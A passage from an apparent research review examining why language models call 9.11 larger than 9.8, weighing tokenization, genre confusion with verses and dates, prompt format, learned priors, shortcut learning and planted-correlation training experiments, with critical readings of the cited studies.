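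GPT-4o's results fit poorly with this explanation of the 9.11 error. Marjieh and colleagues tested the August 2024 version, from a time when users were still finding that ChatGPT called 9.11 larger, yet GPT-4o was nearly perfect with the test tubes. Edit distance also measures only how alike two strings are, so it can't explain why a model would call one of them larger.

Marjieh and colleagues suggest that a model may first use context to decide what type of number it is looking at and then apply the operations for that type. For example, a model that takes 1 and 2 as strings may "add" them to get 12. This is very close to the genre explanation, with "string" in place of "Bible verse", but the researchers left open whether such a decision causes numerical errors.

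### The format of the prompt

Changing a few characters around the question can apparently change Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answer. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Gustavo Sandoval of New York University reports that the model wrongly chose 9.11 in all 1,000 runs when "Q:" came before the question and "A:" after it. With no "Q:" and the word "Answer:" at the end, it correctly chose 9.8 in all 1,000 runs.

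Those 1,000 runs are equivalent to a single run because Sandoval set the temperature to zero. The model always picked its most probable next token, so it gave the same answer each time a prompt was repeated. The confidence interval of 99.7–100% for the repair, described below, is therefore meaningless. The paper also gives an error rate of 95% for Llama's standard chat format in one place and 100% in others, although identical runs should all agree. A comparison with other models lists error rates such as 95% and 25% from ten runs each, but ten runs can only give multiples of 10%.

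Sandoval then looked for the part of the model responsible for the error. Copying the layer 10 attention output from the successful run into the failed run corrected the answer, and copying it the other way caused the error. Copying the attention output at layer 9 or 11 did not correct the answer, and copying whole layers produced gibberish. Attention brings in information from other tokens, so this result suggests that the model handles the surrounding text differently in the two formats and that this difference determines the answer.

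He tried only five pairs of numbers. In each pair, the decimal reading and the label reading disagree:

| Pair | Could both be dates? | Answer in Q&A format | After the transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | yes | wrong | right |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | yes | wrong | still not repaired |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | yes | right | no error to repair |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | yes | right | no error to repair |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | no | right | no error to repair |

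The paper's text says the repair works for 80% of pairs, but the table shows an error on two pairs and a repair on one of them. Sandoval suggests that the repair failed on 10.9 and 10.11 because two-digit numbers have different tokens, but Llama 3 has a single token for 10, just as it does for 9.

These results are hard to explain with any simple account. A model that compared the digits after the dot as whole numbers, or always read the numbers as labels, would get all five pairs wrong. 8.12 can be a date or Bible verse just as 9.11 can, yet Llama compared it correctly with 8.7. Both failures involve a number ending in .11, but with so few pairs this may be chance. The mix of right and wrong answers is consistent with Llama's accuracy of about 55% on Transluce's much larger set of questions.

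Sandoval claims that the 16 even-numbered attention heads (parallel units within the layer) compare numbers and the 16 odd-numbered ones don't. Any eight of the even heads repaired the error, but no set of seven did. I would expect a head's number not to matter, since it is only a position in a list.

The reported testing is also implausible. Trying every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads 50 times each would take more than six million runs, but the paper reports "more than 3,000" trials in total and four to five hours of computing. An appendix also contradicts the main text by presenting the "Q:" prompt as the one that works. Anyone with a copy of Llama could check the basic difference between formats in minutes, and until someone does, it is best to treat the finding as a lead.

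If the difference is real, it counts against tokenization as a full explanation, because the numbers are the same in both prompts. Genre could still explain it, since "Q:" and "A:" are typical of certain kinds of text, such as quizzes and FAQs, and might push the model towards one reading. But Sandoval did not test whether these labels make the model treat 9.11 as a verse or a date.

Sandoval also tried to correct the error by adjusting eight neurons that were more active in the chat format than in the plain one, but this failed. His result doesn't contradict Transluce's success with 500 Bible-verse neurons, because he chose his eight by their activity, not their descriptions. Most of the neurons he listed as firing on 9.11 had similar activity in both formats. The most active one measured 1.80 when the answer was wrong and 1.68 when it was right. If neurons for look-alike text behave the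 same way, their activity alone isn't enough to cause the error, and the rest of the prompt must affect whether that activity leads to it.

### Knowing the answer without giving it

A model might work out which number is larger and still name the other one. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) found this kind of gap with questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?"

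They trained probes to read the larger number from the models' internal activity at the end of the question. Across seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the probes were right 93–99% of the time, but the models' answers were right only 50–70% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 95% and 55%. The similarity to its score on Transluce's questions is a coincidence, as the tasks are different. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, answered correctly 94% of the time, but the researchers had no access to its internal activity.

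The gap in accuracy between the probes and the models' answers probably overstates how much information the models encoded but didn't output. The probes were trained on 8,000 worked examples, whereas the models were given one. The correct answer in that example came second, and Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always named the second number. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the numbers in the example, Llama 2 always named the first. These two models were copying the answer's position and hardly comparing the numbers, and several models did better with more examples. As with the genre classifiers, the models may also never use the information the probes find.

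They also tried to improve the models by fine-tuning them on the same kind of question. Ordinary fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 57% to 92%. In another version, they trained the model and the probe together, minimising

total loss = language loss + 0.02 × probe loss

where a loss is a measure of error. This pushes the model to represent the comparison more clearly as well as to answer correctly. Average accuracy rose to 95%, although Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did slightly worse with the extra term (95.8% instead of 96.4%). The improvement suggests that better internal representations help models answer, but the researchers did not alter those representations directly while a model was answering, so the evidence is indirect.

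Yuchi and colleagues report in a footnote that models compare numbers in the *same* notation with 100% accuracy, which seems to conflict with the known errors on 9.11. The most likely explanation is their choice of numbers. They built their main dataset from whole numbers of two to nine digits, and in a variant they added up to four random decimal digits to each. Two such numbers would rarely have the same whole part, so the digits after the point would rarely matter. If the same-notation test used similar numbers, it would have contained almost no pairs like 9.8 and 9.11, so perfect accuracy would be unsurprising.

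The same method could show where the 9.11 error arises. Researchers could train a probe on decimals where both readings agree, then apply it while the model answers the question about 9.8 and 9.11. If the probe indicates 9.8 but the model answers 9.11, the model has made the right comparison and something later overrides it. If the probe also indicates 9.11, the model more likely misread the numbers from the start. Genre could cause the error in either case, but at different stages.

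### Writing the sum in TeX

In a short blog post, *LLM arithmetic* (2025), Patrick Stevens tests the genre explanation. Models often get 3.9 − 3.11 wrong. The correct answer is 0.79, but a model that treats the 9 as 09 would get −0.02. Stevens attributes the error to dates and Bible verses, and predicts that models will get the subtraction right if something signals that it is mathematics. He therefore put a dollar sign at each end, which is how to write it in TeX, a typesetting system common in mathematics and physics. Every model he tried then got it right, including models that failed on the plain version.

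The post doesn't name the models or give the number of attempts, so it can't show how reliable the effect is. If the effect is real, these models can do the subtraction, but the text around the numbers affects whether they do it correctly. A poor understanding of decimals would then be an unlikely explanation. Tokenization would also be unlikely, unless the dollar signs change how the digits are split.

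TeX could help even if dates and Bible verses weren't the problem. Imitating mathematical writing could make a model more accurate at all sums, because such writing contains more correct arithmetic than ordinary web pages. The model might also associate the dollar sign with money, which people write in decimals. Or almost any change of format might help, as the "Q:" did in Sandoval's experiment. If some kind of label is interfering, Python versions seem a more likely cause than Bible verses for this particular sum.

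Better controls would be easy to add. One is to put the sum between symbols that have no special connection with mathematics, such as asterisks or quotation marks. Another is to use TeX on arithmetic problems that have nothing to do with labels but that the model often gets wrong, such as multiplying two long whole numbers. If TeX helps just as much there, it is improving arithmetic in general. The most useful control would reverse the test by putting the sum after a few lines of release notes. If genre explains the error, the model should make more errors there than after an equally long passage about cooking.

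### Which explanations leave room for genre

The tokenization explanation conflicts with the genre explanation only if tokenization leaves models unable to compare decimals at all, which is unlikely because they succeed when the question is reworded. The genre explanation fits very well with a milder version, in which tokenization makes the numbers ambiguous and genre could lead the model to misread them. The tokens "9", "." and "11" are the same whether they come from a price, a verse or a version number, so the model has to use context to decide what they mean. A bare question about which is bigger provides little context, and a model that has seen many verse and version numbers in this format may read the decimals as labels.

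Digit-by-digit storage can have a similar role. It doesn't determine whether 8 should align with the first or the last digit of 11, and a model that treats the numbers as labels would align it with the last. Marjieh and colleagues suggest that models first select a type of number, and both genre and the format of the prompt could influence that selection.

The serious alternative explanation is that the model applies a rule learned from whole numbers. A whole number with more digits is always larger, provided there are no leading zeros, and a model might apply that rule to the digits after a decimal point without any influence from verses, dates or versions. Common text would still be interfering with a less common task, but that text would be ordinary counting numbers, so removing scripture or release notes from the corpus would not reduce the error.

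Changing the numbers would help show whether the error comes from genre or from comparing the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers. No month has 67 days, and few Bible chapters have 67 verses, so 9.67 looks much less like a date or verse number than 9.11 does. If genre is responsible, models should make fewer mistakes when comparing 9.8 with 9.67. If they are comparing whole numbers, they should make at least as many, since 67 exceeds 8 by more than 11 does. Adding a unit such as kilograms would also help. Dates and verse numbers don't take such units, so a model should be less likely to read 9.11 as one, but it would have no reason to stop comparing 11 with 8.

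## Why would next-word training let a common genre win?

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token of its corpus, whether or not that token correctly answers a question. Suppose the question about 9.8 and 9.11 appeared many times in the corpus. Half the time it was about software releases and the text continued with 9.11, half the time it was about arithmetic and the text continued with 9.8, and nothing earlier in the passage showed which. The training penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave each answer a probability of 50% would have an average penalty of 0.69 (with natural logarithms). A model that always gave 9.8 a probability of 99% and 9.11 the remaining 1% would average 2.31, because its penalty would be large whenever the text continued with 9.11. Training would therefore push the model towards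 giving each answer 50%, although someone who asks the question without context wants only one of them.

### A weighted average over genres

We can write such a prediction as an average over the genres that the text might belong to:

P(answer | context) = sum over genres of P(genre | context) × P(answer | genre, context)

The bar means "given". The last factor is how often that answer follows in that genre. The factor before it is a weight, the probability that the text so far belongs to the genre, and Bayes' rule gives its value:

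P(genre | context) = P(context | genre) × P(genre) / P(context)

A genre therefore gets a large weight if it is common overall or if the words so far are typical of it. P(context) is the same for every genre and just makes the weights add up to 1.

Here is an example with two genres and invented numbers. In the corpus, 20% of dotted pairs like 9.8 and 9.11 are decimals and 80% are labels. The words "which is bigger" are four times likelier to come with a pair in decimal text, since people comparing versions usually ask which is newer. Decimal text always continues with 9.8 and label text with 9.11. The two readings then tie, and there are two obvious ways to break the tie:

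| Change | Decimal reading | Label reading | Probability of 9.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 50% |
| Add a cue 20 times likelier in mathematical text | 0.8 × 20 = 16 | 0.8 | 95% |
| Halve the label text in the corpus | 0.8 | 0.4 | 67% |

A developer would have to delete 95% of the label text to match the effect of the cue. The exact figure depends on the invented numbers, but whatever the numbers, halving a genre's text can only halve its weight, while a few distinctive characters in the prompt can change the balance by a much larger factor.

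The example also shows why a model's behaviour looks so erratic when two answers are almost equally likely. A chatbot that chooses its words with some randomness would give each answer about half the time, which is roughly what Sixth Tone saw. Without that randomness, raising the right answer's probability from 49% to 51% would take the model from always wrong to always right. So if Sandoval's result with "Q:" is real, it may reflect quite a small change inside the model.

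This account is an idealisation, because a model need not contain a list of genres with a probability beside each. Multiplying the 4 by the 20 also assumes that the two cues are independent within each genre. They probably overlap, so the second would add less than it does in the table. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defends Bayesian models of this kind as benchmarks. Even if a system only roughly approximates the ideal, researchers can use the differences to identify what needs another explanation.

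A bigger problem is that the formula is too flexible. The arithmetic is identical if "whole numbers" replaces "labels", so the formula gives no reason to prefer genre over the rival explanation that models compare the digits after the dot as whole numbers. Almost any error will fit if researchers can choose the genres and weights after seeing it. To test the formula, they would first have to count how often dotted pairs are labels in a real corpus, then predict which questions a model will get wrong.

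### Likely and unlikely answers

The probability account comes from McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*. Autoregression here means next-word prediction, and their claim was that its effects persist even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant, such as decoding a cipher. They also started from Bayes' rule, but applied it to answers instead of genres. The best output for a given input is the one that maximises

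P(input | output) × P(output)

P(output) is the prior, the probability of that text before the model sees the input. In a cipher, only one message encodes to the given letters, so the first factor should be zero for every other message and the prior shouldn't matter. But a trained model only estimates the first factor, and it leaves some probability on messages that are almost correct. Suppose it gives 0.9 to "owl" and 0.1 to "own", and "own" is a hundred times more likely in that sentence. Then "own" comes out about 11 times more probable overall. GPT-4 made this mistake when the correct decoding was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?"

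McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks: shift ciphers, a keyboard cipher, Pig Latin, acronyms, counting, sorting, reversing a list of words, swapping articles with neighbouring words, multiplication, a linear function and the birthdays of public figures. In the best-known result, GPT-4 decoded messages in rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. It got 51% right when the answers were ordinary sentences from a news site but only 13% when they were improbable jumbles of words, even though the decoding procedure is the same for both.

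GPT-4 also did better on more common tasks. It scored 82% on ciphers with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, which Julius Caesar used, but 2% with a shift of two. It sorted words into alphabetical order 80% of the time and into reverse order 32% of the time. It sorted numbers almost equally well in ascending and descending order (82% and 80%), so reversal itself wasn't the difficulty. Alphabetical order appears in web text about 150 times as often as its reverse, whereas the two orders for numbers appear about equally often.

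These experiments varied the frequency of answers and tasks, not of genres, so they don't show whether the 9.11 error comes from the prior on answers or from genre. The prior on answers should make a model favour whichever number is the more common string, while genre should make it favour whichever comes later as a label. Testing a pair like 7.5 and 7.13 would separate the two explanations, because 7.5 is almost certainly the more common string but 7.13 is the later label.

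McCoy and colleagues asked two language models to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32. Accuracy rose when the prompt first mentioned that this converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The remark adds nothing to the instructions, but it is a cue to the genre in which the formula is common. An uninformative opening sentence about returning an answer based on an input also helped considerably, so only the further gain from mentioning temperature supports the idea that the cue mattered. That gain was statistically significant for both models.

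The other result is a set of odd decoding mistakes. GPT-4 decoded a message about a decision influenced by the political climate as "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time." "Decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision", so the prior on words can't explain the swap. The instructions were about ciphers, and that vocabulary got into the answer. An irrelevant kind of text did interfere here, but it was in the prompt, whereas a bare question about 9.8 and 9.11 doesn't mention scripture or software.

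Asking these two 2023 models to work step by step made them decode more accurately but did not remove the pattern. A follow-up still found it in OpenAI's o1, a later model trained to reason before answering.

### Looking for the prior inside Llama 3

Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, looked for this prior inside the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They used letter counting, shift ciphers and acronyms, three tasks on which the model tends to give common answers. In one example, the model correctly decoded "jogjefm" letter by letter as i, n, f, i, d, e, l, but then gave the answer as "infield".

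To measure the prior, they asked the model to guess the answer before it saw the coded text. Then they gave it the real question, converted the activity at each of its 32 layers into scores for possible answers as though that layer were the last, and compared each layer's ranking with the guesses. At most layers, the ranking resembled the prior either on every question or on none. The prior therefore seems to show up at particular depths, although this correlation doesn't prove that those layers cause the errors.

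They also tried to reduce its influence. One method was simply to add "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt. The other was fine-tuning, either of the whole model or of a single layer:

| Method | Counting | Shift cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Added sentence | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
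| Fine-tuning the best single layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

None of the test answers appeared in the fine-tuning examples, so memorised answers can't explain the gains. After fine-tuning, the model's accuracy was no longer highest when counting to multiples of ten but fell as the lists got longer, as one would expect if it was really counting.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model already had the information it needed but the prior steered it away. The added sentence is the best evidence for this, since it doesn't explain how to count or form an acronym. A neutral sentence would be the natural control, because an empty one helped GPT-4 with the temperature formula. The fine-tuning results are harder to interpret because the model went through 2,000 to 8,000 examples 50 times, which may be enough to teach it a simple cipher from scratch. Fine-tuning helped much less with multiplication,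 where every answer is rare and the prior should be weak, but three-digit multiplication is also harder to learn.

Probes were inconclusive because their accuracy fell to about zero on answers that were not in their training data. Yuchi and colleagues used probes for an easier task, identifying the larger of two numbers.

No single direction in the model's activity seems to control the prior. Zhang and colleagues tried two published methods that adjust one such direction. The first lowered accuracy slightly on counting, to 9.5%, and by more than two thirds on acronyms, to 3.9%. The second raised accuracy on counting to 19.8% but lowered it on acronyms to 6.7%.

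The easiest of these experiments to run would be simple to adapt to the 9.11 question. One version of the question would include "do not treat these as versions, dates or verses", and the other would include a neutral sentence of the same length. If genre is responsible, the specific warning should help more. With the warning, the model would also have to keep answering correctly on pairs like 9.1 and 9.12.

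### Why training favours frequent and easy rules

So far we have treated the model as an ideal predictor that weighs every genre correctly. Real training introduces biases that mostly favour the common genre.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. One image classifier recognised cows by the grass around them and failed when a cow stood on a beach. Another system seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays, but it was identifying which hospital each scan came from, partly from a metal token on the image, and relying on that hospital's pneumonia rate. Ordinary tests missed both faults because the test images came from the same sources as the training images. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026)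 notes that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut, though the usual accounts agree that shortcuts are easy to learn and generalise badly.

Ordering every dotted pair as labels would be an accurate shortcut. Take the same invented split of 80% labels and 20% decimals, and suppose that nine in ten decimal pairs have the same number of digits after the dot, as prices do. The label rule correctly orders every label pair and all of those decimal pairs, so it fails on at most 2% of pairs. To do better, the model has to learn to tell decimals from labels, which is harder and brings a small improvement on a few cases.

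The training penalty makes this worse. When the correct token has probability *p*, the push to raise its score is proportional to 1 − *p*. Once an easy rule has brought *p* to 0.98, 1 − *p* is only 0.02, so the model learns almost nothing more from examples that fit the rule. Geirhos and colleagues say this encourages a network to stop learning once it finds a simple predictor. Exceptions to the rule still produce a strong push, but they are rare.

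Networks can even rely more on a less accurate clue because it is easier to extract. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial data with two clues to the right answer. One was right 90% of the time. The other was right less often, but they amplified it to make it much easier to extract. When the less accurate clue was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong in the input, networks relied on it more than an optimal classifier would. This bias was greater in deeper networks, while linear networks, the simplest kind, were relatively unbiased.

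Frequency has its own effect. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks whose training data falls into clusters of different sizes. If the centres of the clusters lie at right angles to each other, their results reduce to

error remaining at time *t* = exp(−*ηλt*), where *λ* = *s* + *πm*²

final influence = *πm* / (*s* + *πm*²)

Here *π* is the cluster's share of the data, *m* is the distance of its centre from zero, *s* is the average spread within clusters and *η* is the learning rate. With *m* = 1 and *s* = 0.5, when the error for a cluster with 80% of the data has fallen to 7%, the error for one with 20% is still 25%. After training, the larger cluster still has about twice the influence (0.62 against 0.29). If *s* is close to zero, both values are close to 1, and the clusters differ only in how fast they are learned.

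Lim and colleagues saw similar patterns in image networks, but clusters of pictures are very different from genres of text. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found a more abrupt effect in language models when they mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% of the mix, but learned 80% of their facts when they made up 40%. Longer training barely helped below the threshold, even for a smaller model that saw each biography about 3,000 times. A simple mathematical skill, calculating the slope between two points, showed the same kind of jump. Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses it where it reduces the total penalty most, so it may devote none to a rare subject until that subject passes a certain share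 of the mix.

This only partly fits the 9.11 error. The threshold falls as models grow, and the chatbots of 2024 were far larger than these models and could compare decimals when users reworded the question. But it suggests that removing label text might have a sudden effect rather than a gradual one, which the mixture formula would not predict. A more direct test of all these ideas is to plant a correlation in the training data and check whether the model learns it.

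Frequency and ease also affect what researchers see inside a model. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two things about their input, an easy one and a hard one. The networks eventually reported both perfectly, yet the easy one accounted for far more of the variation in their internal activity. Teaching the hard one first narrowed the gap without closing it. A feature's frequency in the training data also mattered. Strong activity in Bible neurons may therefore partly reflect how common scripture is or how easy it is to recognise, rather than how much those neurons contribute to the answer.

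### One feature can serve several genres

The mixture formula keeps genres apart, but models reuse the same internal parts across them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One feature responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and it made an answer ending in 5 more likely.

The same feature was active in passages with no written sum. One was a table of astronomical measurements, in which an observation began at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted about 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which shows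 that the feature helped to produce the date.

Someone who had seen this feature only in bibliographies might have called it a citation feature and been puzzled to find it active in arithmetic. The Bible neurons could be a similar case if their signal that 11 comes after 8 is also used for version numbers, section numbers and plain counting.

When genres share a feature, training on one improves the model's performance on the others, so sharing is not in itself a defect. A model that had to learn addition separately for tables, citations and textbook sums would need more examples and more capacity, and would probably be worse at all three.

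The drawback is that something else has to determine what the shared feature does in each context. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a line of code containing (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 pushed it towards answering 9 by default. Other features responded to the unfinished calculation and led the model to use the 9 in a further step, so it answered 27. If dotted pairs work similarly, the model might by default name the number whose digits after the dot form the larger whole number. Signs of decimal arithmetic would have to override that default, and a bare question contains few of them.

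Ku and colleagues describe a general pattern in which items that share more features interfere with each other more. Their evidence comes mainly from image-processing models, which mix up the colours and shapes of several objects at once, so applying the pattern to verses and decimals is a guess. If the guess is right, switching off the shared feature would also harm the model's handling of verses, versions and counting, so it would be safer to strengthen the signals that identify decimals.

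## Can the error be produced by planting a correlation in training data?

Most of the evidence so far comes from working back from a finished model to its training text. Researchers can also plant a correlation in the training text and see whether the model then makes the predicted mistake. The closest experiments used sentence patterns, surnames and question formats instead of dotted numbers. They show that accurate training text can make a model give wrong answers to questions that merely resemble it, but they don't show that this happens when a model compares decimals.

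### Why plant a correlation?

A common genre differs from a rare one in many ways. Scripture is both plentiful and distinctive, so if a model handles 9.11 badly, it is hard to tell which of these properties is responsible, if either. Researchers can isolate the effect of a correlation by training two copies of a model on data that is identical except that the correlation is planted in one set. Any difference in the answers beyond the usual variation between runs then comes from the correlation.

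In one experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to judge the sentiment of reviews, using data filtered so that every review mentioning ambiance was positive. In the test reviews, however, mentions of ambiance went with lower sentiment. The model did worse than a copy trained without the correlation, so it had been relying partly on mentions of ambiance.

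In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made this kind of change to real pretraining data. They took saved checkpoints of OLMo 2, a model whose developers publish its data, edited the next batch of text and trained on it. Earlier studies had found that models know a fact better when the two names in it, such as Paris and France, often appear together. When the team replaced the documents containing both names, the model learned fewer of the facts. But its accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common answer, so co-occurrence in that batch was only part of the cause. Verse citations could likewise be only part of the cause of the 9.11 error, and counting them would not show whether that is so.

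A weakness of planting a correlation is that the experimenter decides how strongly the training data favours the shortcut. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) deliberately mislabelled 20% of its examples so that the genuine signal would not override the shortcut too easily. This is reasonable for studying shortcuts, but the result shows only that training can produce an error, not that it did so in a commercial chatbot.

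### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed experiment, in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. They planted syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech. For example, "Where is Paris located?" follows the sequence adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle, as do many other questions.

They took facts from a database derived from Wikipedia, each linking two names by a relation such as country, capital, occupation or genre. Every relation got one template of its own. The wording was deliberately neutral, saying only that the first name had some association with the second, so that it would not give the relation away. The resulting 21,606 examples covered 10,225 subjects and 17 relations, to do with places, people, organisations and creative works. Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion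 parameters on them, then asked the models to complete five kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | What changes | Example from the country template |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | nothing | Paris "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" |
| Synonym | words with similar meanings | Paris "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" |
| Antonym | words with opposite meanings | Paris "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" |
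| Disfluent | random words, same parts of speech | Paris "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" |
| Paraphrase | same meaning, different structure | "a fundamental association exists between" Paris and |

They put each pair of names into its own relation's template and into one from another domain, such as the genre template for Paris and France. These are the accuracies of the chatbot versions, with the pair's own template first and the borrowed one second:

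| Prompt | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

The drop on exact prompts is large at every model size, and it also occurs in the versions without chatbot training (0.92 to 0.47 at 7B). The template would not have mattered if the models had only memorised that Paris goes with France.

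When the prompt used another relation's template, the 7B model's wrong answers were the kind that had always followed that template in training. For Catalonia, the "instance of" template produced "province" instead of the expected answer, Spain. For the United Kingdom, the country template produced "England" instead of London.

These may not be errors, because the wording was neutral and only the template indicated which relation to use. Catalonia is associated with both Spain and the word "province", and a model that picked "province" was following the cue it had been trained on. So the experiment is good evidence that the form of a sentence can decide which of several possible answers a model gives, but weaker evidence that form overrides a clear request. A stricter test would ask unambiguously which country Catalonia is in, while keeping the borrowed template's sequence of parts of speech.

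Asking only whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger falls somewhere in between, because the mention of size is the only sign that the numbers are decimals.

### What the antonyms and the nonsense show

With their own templates, the models did about as well on antonyms as on synonyms, and Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override meaning. But the antonym prompts are not a very clean test. One uses the phrase "lack a superficial detachment" from something, which if anything means being attached to it, because the two reversals cancel out. Another does reverse the meaning, with one name "rarely" connecting to the other, but the sentence has no correct ending, and the familiar name is still a natural guess.

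The disfluent prompts count against a purely grammatical explanation. They keep the sequence of parts of speech, so a model that relied on that sequence alone should have scored around 0.9, but the highest score in the table is 0.27. By these results, most such prompts fail to produce the expected answer, unlike the paper's opening example, in which a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?".

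The results with paraphrases support the same conclusion. The paraphrases drop the template's grammar but keep some of its vocabulary, such as "fundamental association", and the 13B model still did much better with paraphrases of the pair's own template (0.84) than with borrowed ones (0.50). Apparently the models learned a looser cue that combines wording and structure. This does little to weaken the genre explanation, because release notes and scripture have characteristic words as well as characteristic grammar, and nobody has suggested that 9.11 looks like a verse because of parts of speech.

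### Looking for the same thing in models trained by others

Shaib and colleagues also looked for template effects that nobody had planted. They used FlanV2, a collection of training examples made by putting existing data into fixed templates. On Sentiment140, a tweet sentiment task, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on synonym prompts fell from 0.85 in-domain to 0.48 cross-domain. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.36, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 1.00 to 0.44.

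These numbers are weaker evidence than those from the planted data because the researchers could not tell exactly which examples had appeared with which templates in training. Instead, they counted a combination as in-domain if the model answered it correctly with the exact template and as cross-domain if it didn't, and left out examples that the model got right with every template. They then compared rewordings of prompts that had worked with rewordings of prompts that had failed. Any model that is sensitive to phrasing, for whatever reason, will do better on the first group. Some of the fall from 0.85 to 0.48 was therefore inevitable, and the study has no baseline to show how much.

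Llama-4-Maverick's results were mixed. On Sentiment140, its accuracy on synonyms was 0.33 both in-domain and cross-domain, its accuracy on paraphrases was higher cross-domain (0.67 against 0.50), and its best in-domain score, 0.83, was on the nonsense prompts. These results probably aren't worth interpreting, because the test seems to have had very few items. All four in-domain scores are multiples of one sixth, and all four cross-domain scores are multiples of one ninth. On E-SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, Llama's accuracy on synonyms barely changed (0.84 to 0.81), which Shaib and colleagues interpret as a sign of memorisation. They call their findings on GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because only OLMo is known to have trained on these datasets.

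### Turning the correlation up and down

In the template experiment the correlation was perfect, which almost never happens in real text. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, varied its strength. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city, and wrote short biographies of 10,000 of them in 50 different wordings. A number *ρ* between 0 and 1 set how much a surname revealed. With probability *ρ*, a person's attribute was the one assigned to their surname, and otherwise it was random. If there are *K* possible values, the share of people who fit the surname rule is

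*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*K*

so with *ρ* = 0.9 and 100 cities, about 90% of people come from "their" surname's city.

Wang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on these biographies and continued pretraining SmolLM2-1.7B on a mixture of biographies and web text. As *ρ* rose, the models increasingly used the surname rule to answer questions about people who weren't in the data.

The study focuses on hallucination detectors, methods that try to tell a model's invented answers from its remembered ones. Some look for signs of uncertainty in the probabilities of the output tokens, while others read the model's internal activity. To test them on the models trained from scratch, the researchers took 2,000 people from the training data and made a fictitious twin of each by changing the middle name. The detectors had to separate answers about the original people from answers about their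 twins. Some did this well at *ρ* = 0, but their performance fell sharply as *ρ* increased. The model shows uncertainty about unfamiliar people when it has no surname rule to guess from, but a strong rule makes it as confident in its guesses as in its remembered answers.

A simplified mathematical version gives the same result. Suppose that in some region of the data the right output is +1 in 99% of cases and −1 in the rest, so the average is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, models that fit their training data perfectly and still generalise give outputs close to 0.98 for new points in that region. A detector that flags any output below a fixed threshold, say 0.9, will therefore miss these guesses.

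This result is limited as evidence about 9.11 because the surname rule filled gaps in what the models had learned without overriding it. On people whose attributes the models had learned, strong correlations lowered accuracy, but almost entirely because models that had learned to decline questions about unfamiliar people now answered "I don't know" too often. They hardly ever gave a familiar person a wrong attribute. The genre explanation requires more than filling gaps, since genre associations would have to make a model that can compare decimals get the comparison wrong.

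In another version, Wang and colleagues planted the correlation during fine-tuning instead, linking a fixed question template to questions about a person's profession. A detector based on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to the model, was almost perfect without the link but failed badly when the link was strong. A question template is closer to genre than a surname is, but the task is still recall.

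### When format overrides what a model knows

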